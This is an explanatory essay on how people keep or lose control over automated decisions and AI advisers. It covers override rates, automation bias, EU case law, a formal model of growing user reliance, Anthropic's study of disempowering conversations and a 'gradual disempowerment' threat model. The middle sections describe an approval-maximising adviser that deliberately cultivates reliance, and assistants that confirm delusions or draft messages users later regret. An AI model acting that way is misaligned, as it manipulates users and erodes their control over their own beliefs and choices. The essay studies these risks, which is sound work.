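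The obvious test of whether people have real authority over a machine is how often they overrule it. In 2014 Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A program assigned each profile based on the person's answers to a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks changed 0.58% of profiles. According to accounts of the scheme, clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors and believed the program was objective. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019, after its constitutional court objected that the rules on what data to collect should have been in a statute.

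Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will suffer more violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program assigns a risk level, which affects how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, reported in a 2022 audit that they kept the program's level in about 95% of assessments.

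Other officials often overrule the machine. A Kentucky law of 2011 required judges to presume that defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate should go free before trial without paying bail. Megan Stevenson's study *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges overrode this presumption more than two-thirds of the time. The judges had long experience of such decisions, and they could be named in the newspaper if a defendant they released committed a murder.

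It is tempting to rank these officials by their independence, with the judges at the top and the Polish clerks at the bottom. But a low override rate can mean that officials defer to bad advice or that the advice is good. If q is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that officials overrule, and f the share of right ones that they overrule,

override rate = qc + (1 − q)f.

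The Polish clerks overruled 0.58% of profiles, but that rate doesn't show what share of the errors they caught. Suppose they never overruled a correct profile. They then caught every error if 0.58% of the profiles were wrong, but fewer than 3 in every 100 errors if 20% were wrong. A high rate is equally ambiguous, because Kentucky's judges may have been correcting the tool or ignoring good advice.

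Officers couldn't lower the risk level VioGén assigned, so the 5% rate of changes doesn't show how often they thought it was too high. What happened to the women doesn't settle whether the program's advice was sound. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings had found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. Those are terrible failures, but most of the women the police assess fall into the lower categories, and very few of them are killed. To know whether officers should have overruled the program more often, we would need to know whether they could have told those 55 women apart from the many others with the same rating.

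Override rates can also understate how much control officials have. A clerk who wants a different profile for someone may suggest a different answer to the questionnaire so that the program produces the result she wants. This will not be recorded as an override, even though she decided the case.

### Testing people with wrong advice

An experimenter who plants the errors knows which recommendations are wrong and can measure c directly. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors were given recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into three of the six.

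The doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% on their diagnoses, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Nobody had to follow the recommendations. The gap of nearly 12 points is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points. The study is small, and written cases leave out much that a doctor could learn from seeing a patient in person. Still, it shows that training in AI and the freedom to ignore it don't reliably protect people from its mistakes.

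Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers were right only 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%. Even the very experienced readers were therefore wrong more than half the time, though most of them could presumably have chosen the right category alone.

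People can also adopt a machine's biases. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. An employer using such recommendations would have a discriminatory process even if a person made every hiring decision.

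There is good evidence that officials can still use their own judgment when a machine advises them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and even when overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval.

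These results conflict less than they seem to, because the staff in Allegheny County had evidence that didn't come from the score. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, their E was well above zero. People judging an unfamiliar image or six paragraphs of text have less evidence to weigh against a confident suggestion. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who can telephone the claimant is therefore a better safeguard than one with the same powers who sees only the program's summary. She is also more likely to keep the skill that checking requires.

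### What "solely" means in European law

European data protection law also raises the question of when a person's signature is enough to make a decision human. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would usually have such an effect. Fully automated decisions of this kind are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person affected has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision.

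Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, an agency cannot avoid the article by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The caseworker has the authority. It is much less clear whether she can meet the competence requirement with ten minutes per file, or how a regulator would find out, since an override rate of 0.58% is consistent with either answer.

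In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company's machine scored a loan applicant and a person at another company decided whether to lend. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency, supplied an unfavourable score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the weights behind the score as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

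The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that Article 22 would not protect the woman if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank, which had never seen the calculation, could not.

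In effect, the court based its ruling on SCHUFA's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority. It didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and a bank that turns down 70% of applicants with poor scores might argue that it still uses its own judgement. The ruling covers a lender who follows an excellent score after careful thought as well as one who follows it out of laziness, since both draw strongly on it. That seems right for a rule about contesting decisions, because an applicant wrongly refused on the basis of a generally accurate score needs a way to object as much as anyone else.

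The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. It is less clear how far the same reasoning applies to the benefit claimant, whose caseworker relies on a program that the agency itself runs. The women whom VioGén assesses mostly have to rely on other law, because a separate EU directive covers data that the police use to prevent crime.

A further judgment made Article 22 more useful where it does apply. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. It suggested that an acceptable explanation could tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An explanation of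 this kind would tell the benefit claimant that the choice about the payslip had determined the result.

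## How reliance on an adviser grows and what it costs

Before she applies again, the benefit claimant might ask an AI assistant which documents to send. She has all the formal authority, because she can ignore its suggestions and nothing happens until she acts. Some researchers have proposed making powerful AI systems safe in this way, by letting them only answer questions. The long-suspected weakness of this approach is that the person who reads the answers acts on them.

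Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out what can happen when the habit of following advice grows with use. In his example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and could not work out the route herself. She still wants to go to the same places, and no single piece of advice harmed her.

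### The arithmetic of reliance

Reliance, written ε (epsilon), is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser's messages. In each round she does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. In the next round her reliance is

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η (eta) is how strongly the message builds new reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, while a plain answer's may be zero. Growth slows as ε rises, because less of her behaviour is left for the adviser to influence.

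Suppose δ is 0.05, η is 0.10, and she starts by following the advice 10% of the time. After one round her reliance is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185. After two rounds it is 0.257, and after ten it is about 0.56. It settles near 0.67, where the amount that fades each round equals the amount the messages add. In general this level is η/(η + δ), whatever her starting point. If reliance never fades, it approaches 1.

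Reliance falls more slowly than it grew. If the adviser switches to plain answers after the tenth round, the person's reliance drops by 5% of what remains each round and takes about 33 rounds to return to 10%.

### What she can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the value she can guarantee by following her best plan, whatever the adviser says. In his smallest example, she chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Without the adviser, she always does the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, she does it with probability ε, which is her reliance on the adviser, so she can guarantee an average of only 1 − ε per round. That is 0.90 when her reliance is 0.10, and 0.33 when it is 0.67.

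If the adviser always recommends the hard task instead, she does it every time and gets the full value of 1. Her guarantee is still 0.33, because she could not resist if the recommendations changed. Oberman presents this as a quantitative version of Pettit's non-domination. He proves that more reliance never raises the guarantee, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone.

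His disempowerment index compares what she could have achieved alone at the start with what she can expect now. It has three parts:

disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit.

Displacement is how much worse her situation has become, judged by what she could achieve from it without the adviser. Channel loss is the further value she can't guarantee because of her reliance. The benevolence credit is how much better she can do with the actual adviser than with the worst possible one.

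Suppose, using invented figures, that she could have achieved a value of 10 alone at the start. She then followed advice to sell her car, and could now achieve only 7 alone. Her reliance reduces what she can guarantee to 4, but the adviser is fairly helpful, so she can expect 6. Displacement is 3, channel loss is 3 and the credit is 2, so the index is 4. The index is negative if the adviser leaves her better off than she would have been alone.

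When an adviser is kind, the total index can be low despite a large channel loss. For example, a person whose adviser always recommends the hard task has an index of zero, even at a reliance of 0.67. Anyone who used this index would need to publish its parts beside the total.

### When it pays to build reliance

An adviser can build reliance without being malicious. Oberman considers one that maximises the approval its user gives each message. In every round it can send either the most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. He assumes that people rate the same answer more highly when they rely on the adviser more, so the less useful answer loses some approval now but gains some in every later round.

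In his numerical example, the reliance-building message costs 0.1 of approval. If reliance is zero, the message raises it by 0.01, and nothing fades during the session. This adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. Approval one round ahead counts for 0.95 as much as approval now, approval two rounds ahead for 0.95², and so on. If the adviser sends such a message in the first of fifteen rounds, it earns back

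0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost. A sixteenth round adds one more term and brings the return to about 0.102. If reliance returns to zero after each session, the best policy is therefore never to cultivate it in fifteen-round sessions, and to do so in sixteen-round ones.

The change at the sixteenth round is small. Only the first message is worth sending, and the person's reliance reaches just 1%. Much more reliance can build up in a relationship with no end. With the same figures, the adviser cultivates reliance for 64 rounds and stops when it reaches about 47%. If approval in the next round counts 99% as much as approval now, the adviser stops at about 90%. An evaluator who tested the system only in short conversations could see good answers but would learn little about how it behaves over a year.

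### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman shows that a developer cannot give users lasting protection by checking before release that they follow the adviser too little for any single message to change much. A message can change behaviour only to the extent that the person currently relies on the adviser, so every message passes a test set at the current level of reliance, even as that level rises. No bound based only on reliance at launch can rule out a nearly total loss later.

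A cap that holds reliance below a fixed level throughout the relationship limits the channel loss, but the general bound is weak. If ε is the cap and γ (gamma) is how much the next round counts, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.95, a value of 1 in every round adds up to 20. With a 5% cap, the bound is 0.05/0.0025, which is also 20, so only a lower cap guarantees that some value remains. Some situations are much safer than this worst case. In the two-task example, a person with a 5% cap loses at most 5% of her value.

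A cap doesn't undo what past advice has done, either. Suppose the adviser recommends in every round that the claimant give up a tenancy she could never get back, and each time there is a 5% chance that she follows the advice. The chance that she still has the flat after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

If sessions are short enough, resetting reliance after each one removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate it, but doesn't limit how much it can grow within a session. If each message had an η of 0.10, reliance could still go from zero to 0.77 by the fifteenth round, for instance because the adviser pursued something other than approval. The reset also has to clear the user's habit of trusting the assistant, which may remain after the assistant's memory is wiped. If the habit remains, an adviser optimised over many sessions could make up in later sessions for what it gave up to build that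 trust.

Both measures have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset discards the memory that makes an assistant useful to someone with a long illness or a complicated case. Oberman also points out that people in the institutions enforcing a cap may rely on the adviser themselves.

### What the model assumes and omits

The least realistic assumption is that the quality of the advice doesn't affect reliance. A driver who twice ends up at the wrong hospital will probably start checking the map. Oberman deliberately leaves this effect out because he wants results that hold even in the worst case. That is reasonable for testing a safeguard, but it makes the equation unsuitable for forecasting how much real users will come to rely on an assistant.

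Oberman also assumes that a person either obeys a message or acts as if she hadn't read it. Real drivers can do something in between. For example, a driver who is told to turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who uses advice this way can guarantee herself at least as much as the person in the model can, so the model tends to overstate her loss. Oberman leaves open whether what she can guarantee herself would fall steadily as her reliance rises.

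The model also holds the person's wants and unaided skill fixed, and changes in either could make matters worse than it implies. An adviser might change her wants, and she would then pursue the new aims willingly. If she could achieve only 0.8 per round alone after years of disuse, a reset that brought her reliance to zero would restore her guarantee to 0.8, not to 1. A single number for reliance also can't describe someone who accepts every driving direction but no medical advice.

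### Other ways to measure the same loss

AI researchers have proposed several other measures of power. One of them, Alexander Turner and colleagues' POWER, is the best value an agent could achieve under each possible goal, averaged across many goals. Oberman objects that the result depends on how likely each goal is assumed to be, and that it counts luck as control. If someone receives a large prize whatever she does, her POWER is high even though she controls nothing.

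Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. A person who can choose any of eight doors, each with a different result, has three bits of empowerment, even if she wants nothing behind any of them. For this reason, Oberman doesn't use empowerment to measure loss.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person can effectively reach, allowing for her limited knowledge and reasoning. If V is her probability of reaching a goal when she tries, one version of their metric is

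W = log₂ (sum of V² over all goals).

If she can bring about either of two outcomes for certain, she has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, each outcome's V is ½ and she has zero bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable control count for more. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase this kind of power, with extra weight for people who have little of it. Oberman studies how an adviser with a different aim gradually reduces it.

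The table applies one-round versions of these measures to the person with two tasks. Her reliance is two thirds in the last two columns. Guaranteed value is calculated on the assumption that she wants to do the hard task, and POWER on the assumption that she is equally likely to want either task.

| Measure | No reliance | Adviser always recommends the easy task | Adviser always recommends what she would have chosen |
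|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| POWER | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.20 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective number of goals, in bits | 1 bit | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |

All four measures fall when the adviser always pushes her towards the easy task. When the adviser agrees with her, only guaranteed value falls, because the other three measures here depend on what the adviser recommends. Someone who thinks that power over a person takes nothing from her unless it is used has reason to prefer one of those three.

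### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use a real adviser by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used software that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read individual ones.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her picture of reality by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressuring her to rank economic growth above wildlife when she cares more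 about wildlife. Or it could distort her actions by drafting a public comment that she sends although it doesn't express her view.

This definition concerns what happens to the person in a particular situation, so it doesn't count deference or lost skill as disempowering by themselves. Children properly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to accept another person's authority. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values. On their account, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost power unless she needed that skill to perceive the world accurately or act on her values.

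Whether Oberman's driver is disempowered depends on the definition. She reaches the places she wants to go, so she isn't situationally disempowered, but she can no longer guarantee most of the outcomes she once could. The situational definition is more useful for judging whether advice is harming people now, but it doesn't cover what would happen to her if the assistant became unreliable or its owner began to steer drivers past particular shops.

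### How the ratings worked

Transcripts rarely show what a person values or what she does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make distortion possible. They compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls access to drugs and shapes what the patient believes about her own health. That dependence creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

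A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for reality distortion, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. For action distortion, a user asking whether to send a message now is a mild case, and a user handing over many decisions in different areas of life is a severe one.

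The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "severe" from the model and a "moderate" from a person count as close enough. Severe cases are rare, so even small errors matter. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe reality distortion reported. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

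Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the research:

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

All three severe rates are below one in a thousand. At the same rates, though, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Other companies' assistants could well have different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

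### Potential and actual disempowerment

The model also checked conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as regret about a message the user had sent or a decision based on a false belief. It found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Such signs appeared in about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion and about 2% of those with the same potential for action distortion.

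The model detected no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because the method works only if people reveal what happened in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a break-up message a month later has no particular reason to tell the assistant.

The summaries describe people who adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most kept believing the theories. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, and some said the words weren't really theirs.

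The potential for distortion varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. (Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for all three.) The rate for software development was below 1%, and software accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks about her marriage.

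In Oberman's model, only the adviser's messages change reliance. In the summarized conversations, however, people usually asked for the judgment or the script themselves, accepted it with little resistance and came back for the next one. Severe reliance and dependency, where people said they couldn't function without the assistant, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Greater reliance was correlated with more disempowerment potential and more signs that distortion had occurred, but a crisis in someone's life could explain the correlation.

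### The trend and the approval ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment became more common in the summer and less common at the end of the period.

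Part of the rise in potential came from a growing share of conversations on risky topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. New Claude models appeared shortly before the sharpest increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of the rise, which continued gradually over several months. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with an assistant.

The rise could even be an artefact of who leaves feedback. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and another 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the complaints disappear and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 8.3% (50 of 600), although nobody has become more dependent. We can't tell from the feedback data how much of the observed increase arose this way.

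Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, of any of the three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average when the transcript contained signs that a value judgment or action had actually been distorted. It stayed above average for actual reality distortion, presumably because people who adopt a false belief don't know it is false.

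These ratings give some support to Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but they don't establish it, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. Training with such a model may therefore reward reliance less than training on raw thumbs-up ratings would, but it doesn't reliably discourage reliance.

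### Does the skill disappear?

Oberman assumes that people's unaided skill stays constant, and single transcripts can't show whether they are losing that skill. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors do worse without AI after working with it.

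In that study, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

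This may be a loss of skill, but the study wasn't randomised. Different patients, a seasonal change or a trend that had already begun could each explain some of the difference. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate, and they might instead have paid less attention when the software was off.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested for these effects in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

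| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after they used the software, so they saw no evidence of lasting learning or lost skill.

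For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, though it does count against one as large as in Poland. The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish study measured adenomas at clinics where AI was in routine use, while the Norwegian trial measured larger polyps after the software was removed. The software didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so the evidence about beginners is even weaker.

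If the Polish result reflects lost skill, it would probably count as disempowering even under Sharma and colleagues' narrower definition. A doctor who misses a growth when the software is off perceives the patient less accurately than she once did. In Oberman's terms, her reliance could be zero even though the best she can do unaided has become worse.

### What would connect the model to the data

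None of the conversation data gives a value for ε. A person might follow an assistant on two thirds of her everyday choices without ever having a conversation rated moderate, while someone else might do almost everything for herself but send one disastrous message. To estimate reliance, researchers would have to know what the same person would have done with different advice.

They could find out by randomly choosing which of several equally good options to recommend, such as two routes of the same length. Suppose a driver takes the northern route 82% of the time when the assistant recommends it, and 22% of the time when it recommends the southern one. If she fits the model, her reliance is 0.82 − 0.22 = 0.60. This is Dahl's measure of power, M, with the assistant as A and the driver as B.

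Repeating the test over months would show how reliance changes, and a break from the assistant would show how fast reliance fades. If the driver's reliance went from 0.60 to 0.57 after one round without use, δ would be 0.05. Researchers could then estimate η for plain and flattering answers by giving each style to a different group. They could also show the same answer to people with different levels of reliance, to see whether those who rely more on the assistant rate the answer higher. A further test could vary how often the advice is wrong, since Oberman's equation does not account for users who learn from bad advice.

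Sharma and colleagues call for studies that follow people across several conversations, along with interviews and randomised trials. Such studies should also have people do some tasks without the assistant, as the Norwegian doctors did. Otherwise, someone who relies on the assistant less could seem to have regained control even if she can no longer do the task well by herself.

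## How partial losses add up across the economy, culture and the state

One driver forgetting how to find her way hardly affects anyone else, but when machines do most of a country's work, its government and companies may have less reason to care what anyone there wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could eventually leave nearly everyone without control, even if no AI system ever tries to take it.

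The argument has six steps. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, despite wars and pollution. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. If machines supply the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Machines may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, including things that harm people. A failure in one system can then spread to others, as when a rich industry buys influence over its regulators. If all three systems fail together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

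Because institutions need people to do their work, those people have control that is easy to overlook. If a benefits agency secretly ordered its staff to refuse all single mothers, some caseworkers would probably leak the order or carry it out badly. A program doing their job would immediately apply it to every file. Each caseworker has little control alone, but managers who depend on caseworkers have to consider what their staff will put up with.

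Losing paid work also weakens deliberate control. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the US economy, and most people's spending money comes from wages. Someone who loses her wages therefore loses most of her influence over what companies produce.

This could begin well before machines work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people on a team mostly accept the assistant's suggestions, the team's work may express values that none of them holds. The team can still win business by being faster.

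### Why organisations hand over decisions

*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how competition could lead people to hand control to AI systems. A financial firm lets an AI system trade and beats its rivals, so they copy it. Politicians win elections with AI advisers, and their opponents start using them too. Those who delegate first gain power, so nobody at that stage has much reason to feel disempowered. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI system and see the share price collapse because the system's strategy was better. Officials might want to change a public service but not understand its software well enough to do it.

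In an invented example, two trading firms each decide whether a person must approve large trades. The table gives one firm's yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps human approval | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops it | 14 | 8 |

The firm earns more by dropping human approval, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it, and each earns 8 when both could have earned 10. Their trading systems follow their instructions throughout. Either firm could restore human approval tomorrow, but it would lose 4 a year if the other didn't do the same.

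### From wages to a government's reasons to listen

Governments also depend on people for tax revenue. Suppose a country's economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. Machines then double output but cut total wages to 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
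| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital income | 8 | 36 |
| Total tax | 26 | 42 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

After the change, the government has 62% more money, so there is no budget crisis to alert anyone. But suppose better schools would raise wages by 10% and cost 1.5 a year. Before the change, they bring in an extra 1.8 in tax and pay for themselves. Afterwards, they bring in only 0.6. A finance minister who cares only about revenue would build the schools before the change but not after it, although the children would benefit either way.

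The same reasoning applies to health care, to roads that mainly take people to work, and to protest. A general strike that stops all wages for a month threatens much more of the government's income in the first economy than in the second.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that machines could also weaken governments' other reasons to listen to their citizens. A state needs clerks to run its offices and soldiers to obey its orders. Rulers have sometimes fallen because their troops refused to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and policing would make rulers less dependent on their troops' consent.

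An elected government still needs votes, however, and people without wages can vote. A shift in the tax burden from workers to companies doesn't by itself explain why a government would stop fearing them. Something also has to weaken elections, such as money from the companies that now pay most of the tax, or politicians' dependence on advice that voters can't check. The argument is therefore more convincing for countries where elections are already weak.

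### What oil states can tell us

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that depend little on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual examples. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show what can happen when a state doesn't need its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the tokens that AI models process, makes the same comparison and warns that governments will lose their incentive to look after people once most revenue comes from taxing AI.

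*Position* also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't credible for Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have long spent oil money on public jobs and free health care for citizens. But Saudi citizens have no national election in which they could replace their government. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect a loss of political control than poverty.

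Statistical studies disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that resource wealth did not generally make a country less democratic. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

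If Ross and Andersen are right, oil does political damage when the money reaches the state, which fits the tax chain well. But there is better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies, and Norway has stayed firmly democratic since it found oil in 1969. So the oil states give some reason to worry about how an autocracy would use AI revenue, but much less reason to expect that such revenue would lead Norway or Canada to stop heeding voters.

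The comparison could also understate the danger. Oil revenue can pay soldiers and tax inspectors but can't do their jobs, so even a very rich oil state depends on many people's cooperation. A state whose machines both earned its income and carried out its orders would need far fewer people. No country has been in that position, so neither side of the oil debate can tell us what would follow.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

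Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when people lose influence but stay well off, and may even grow richer. A comfortable citizen with no way to replace the government is one example. Disempowerment is absolute when the loss is severe enough to put basic needs or freedoms at risk.

A retired teacher with a secure pension can lose economic influence or become poorer. Suppose machines make the economy fifty times larger and her pension triples. She can buy more than ever, but her share of all spending has fallen to 6% of what it was, and companies have little reason to design anything for people like her. In another future, her pension doubles, but automated companies bid up the price of land and electricity until everything she needs costs three times as much. She can then afford a third less than before, and if this continues she will eventually go without food or heating.

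People who have enough to eat can still suffer an absolute loss. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their more extreme scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm", which are fed but have no freedom.

A relative loss of control can be as permanent as an absolute one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. A retired teacher in that future might not object for years, because the things she buys keep getting better.

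### When one system repairs another

The state could replace lost wages by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Someone with a job and a vote can fall back on her wages when the government ignores her. If the government also pays her only income, being ignored could leave her with neither money nor political influence.

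Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, but such a payment can easily change. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Most Alaskans had other income, but a similar cut would be far more dangerous for people who had nothing else to live on and no work they could threaten to stop doing.

People without wages would still be better off with redistribution than without it, but its design affects how much they depend on the state. The researcher Tom Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone capital, with a legal duty to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision each year, though they would still need the state to enforce their ownership.

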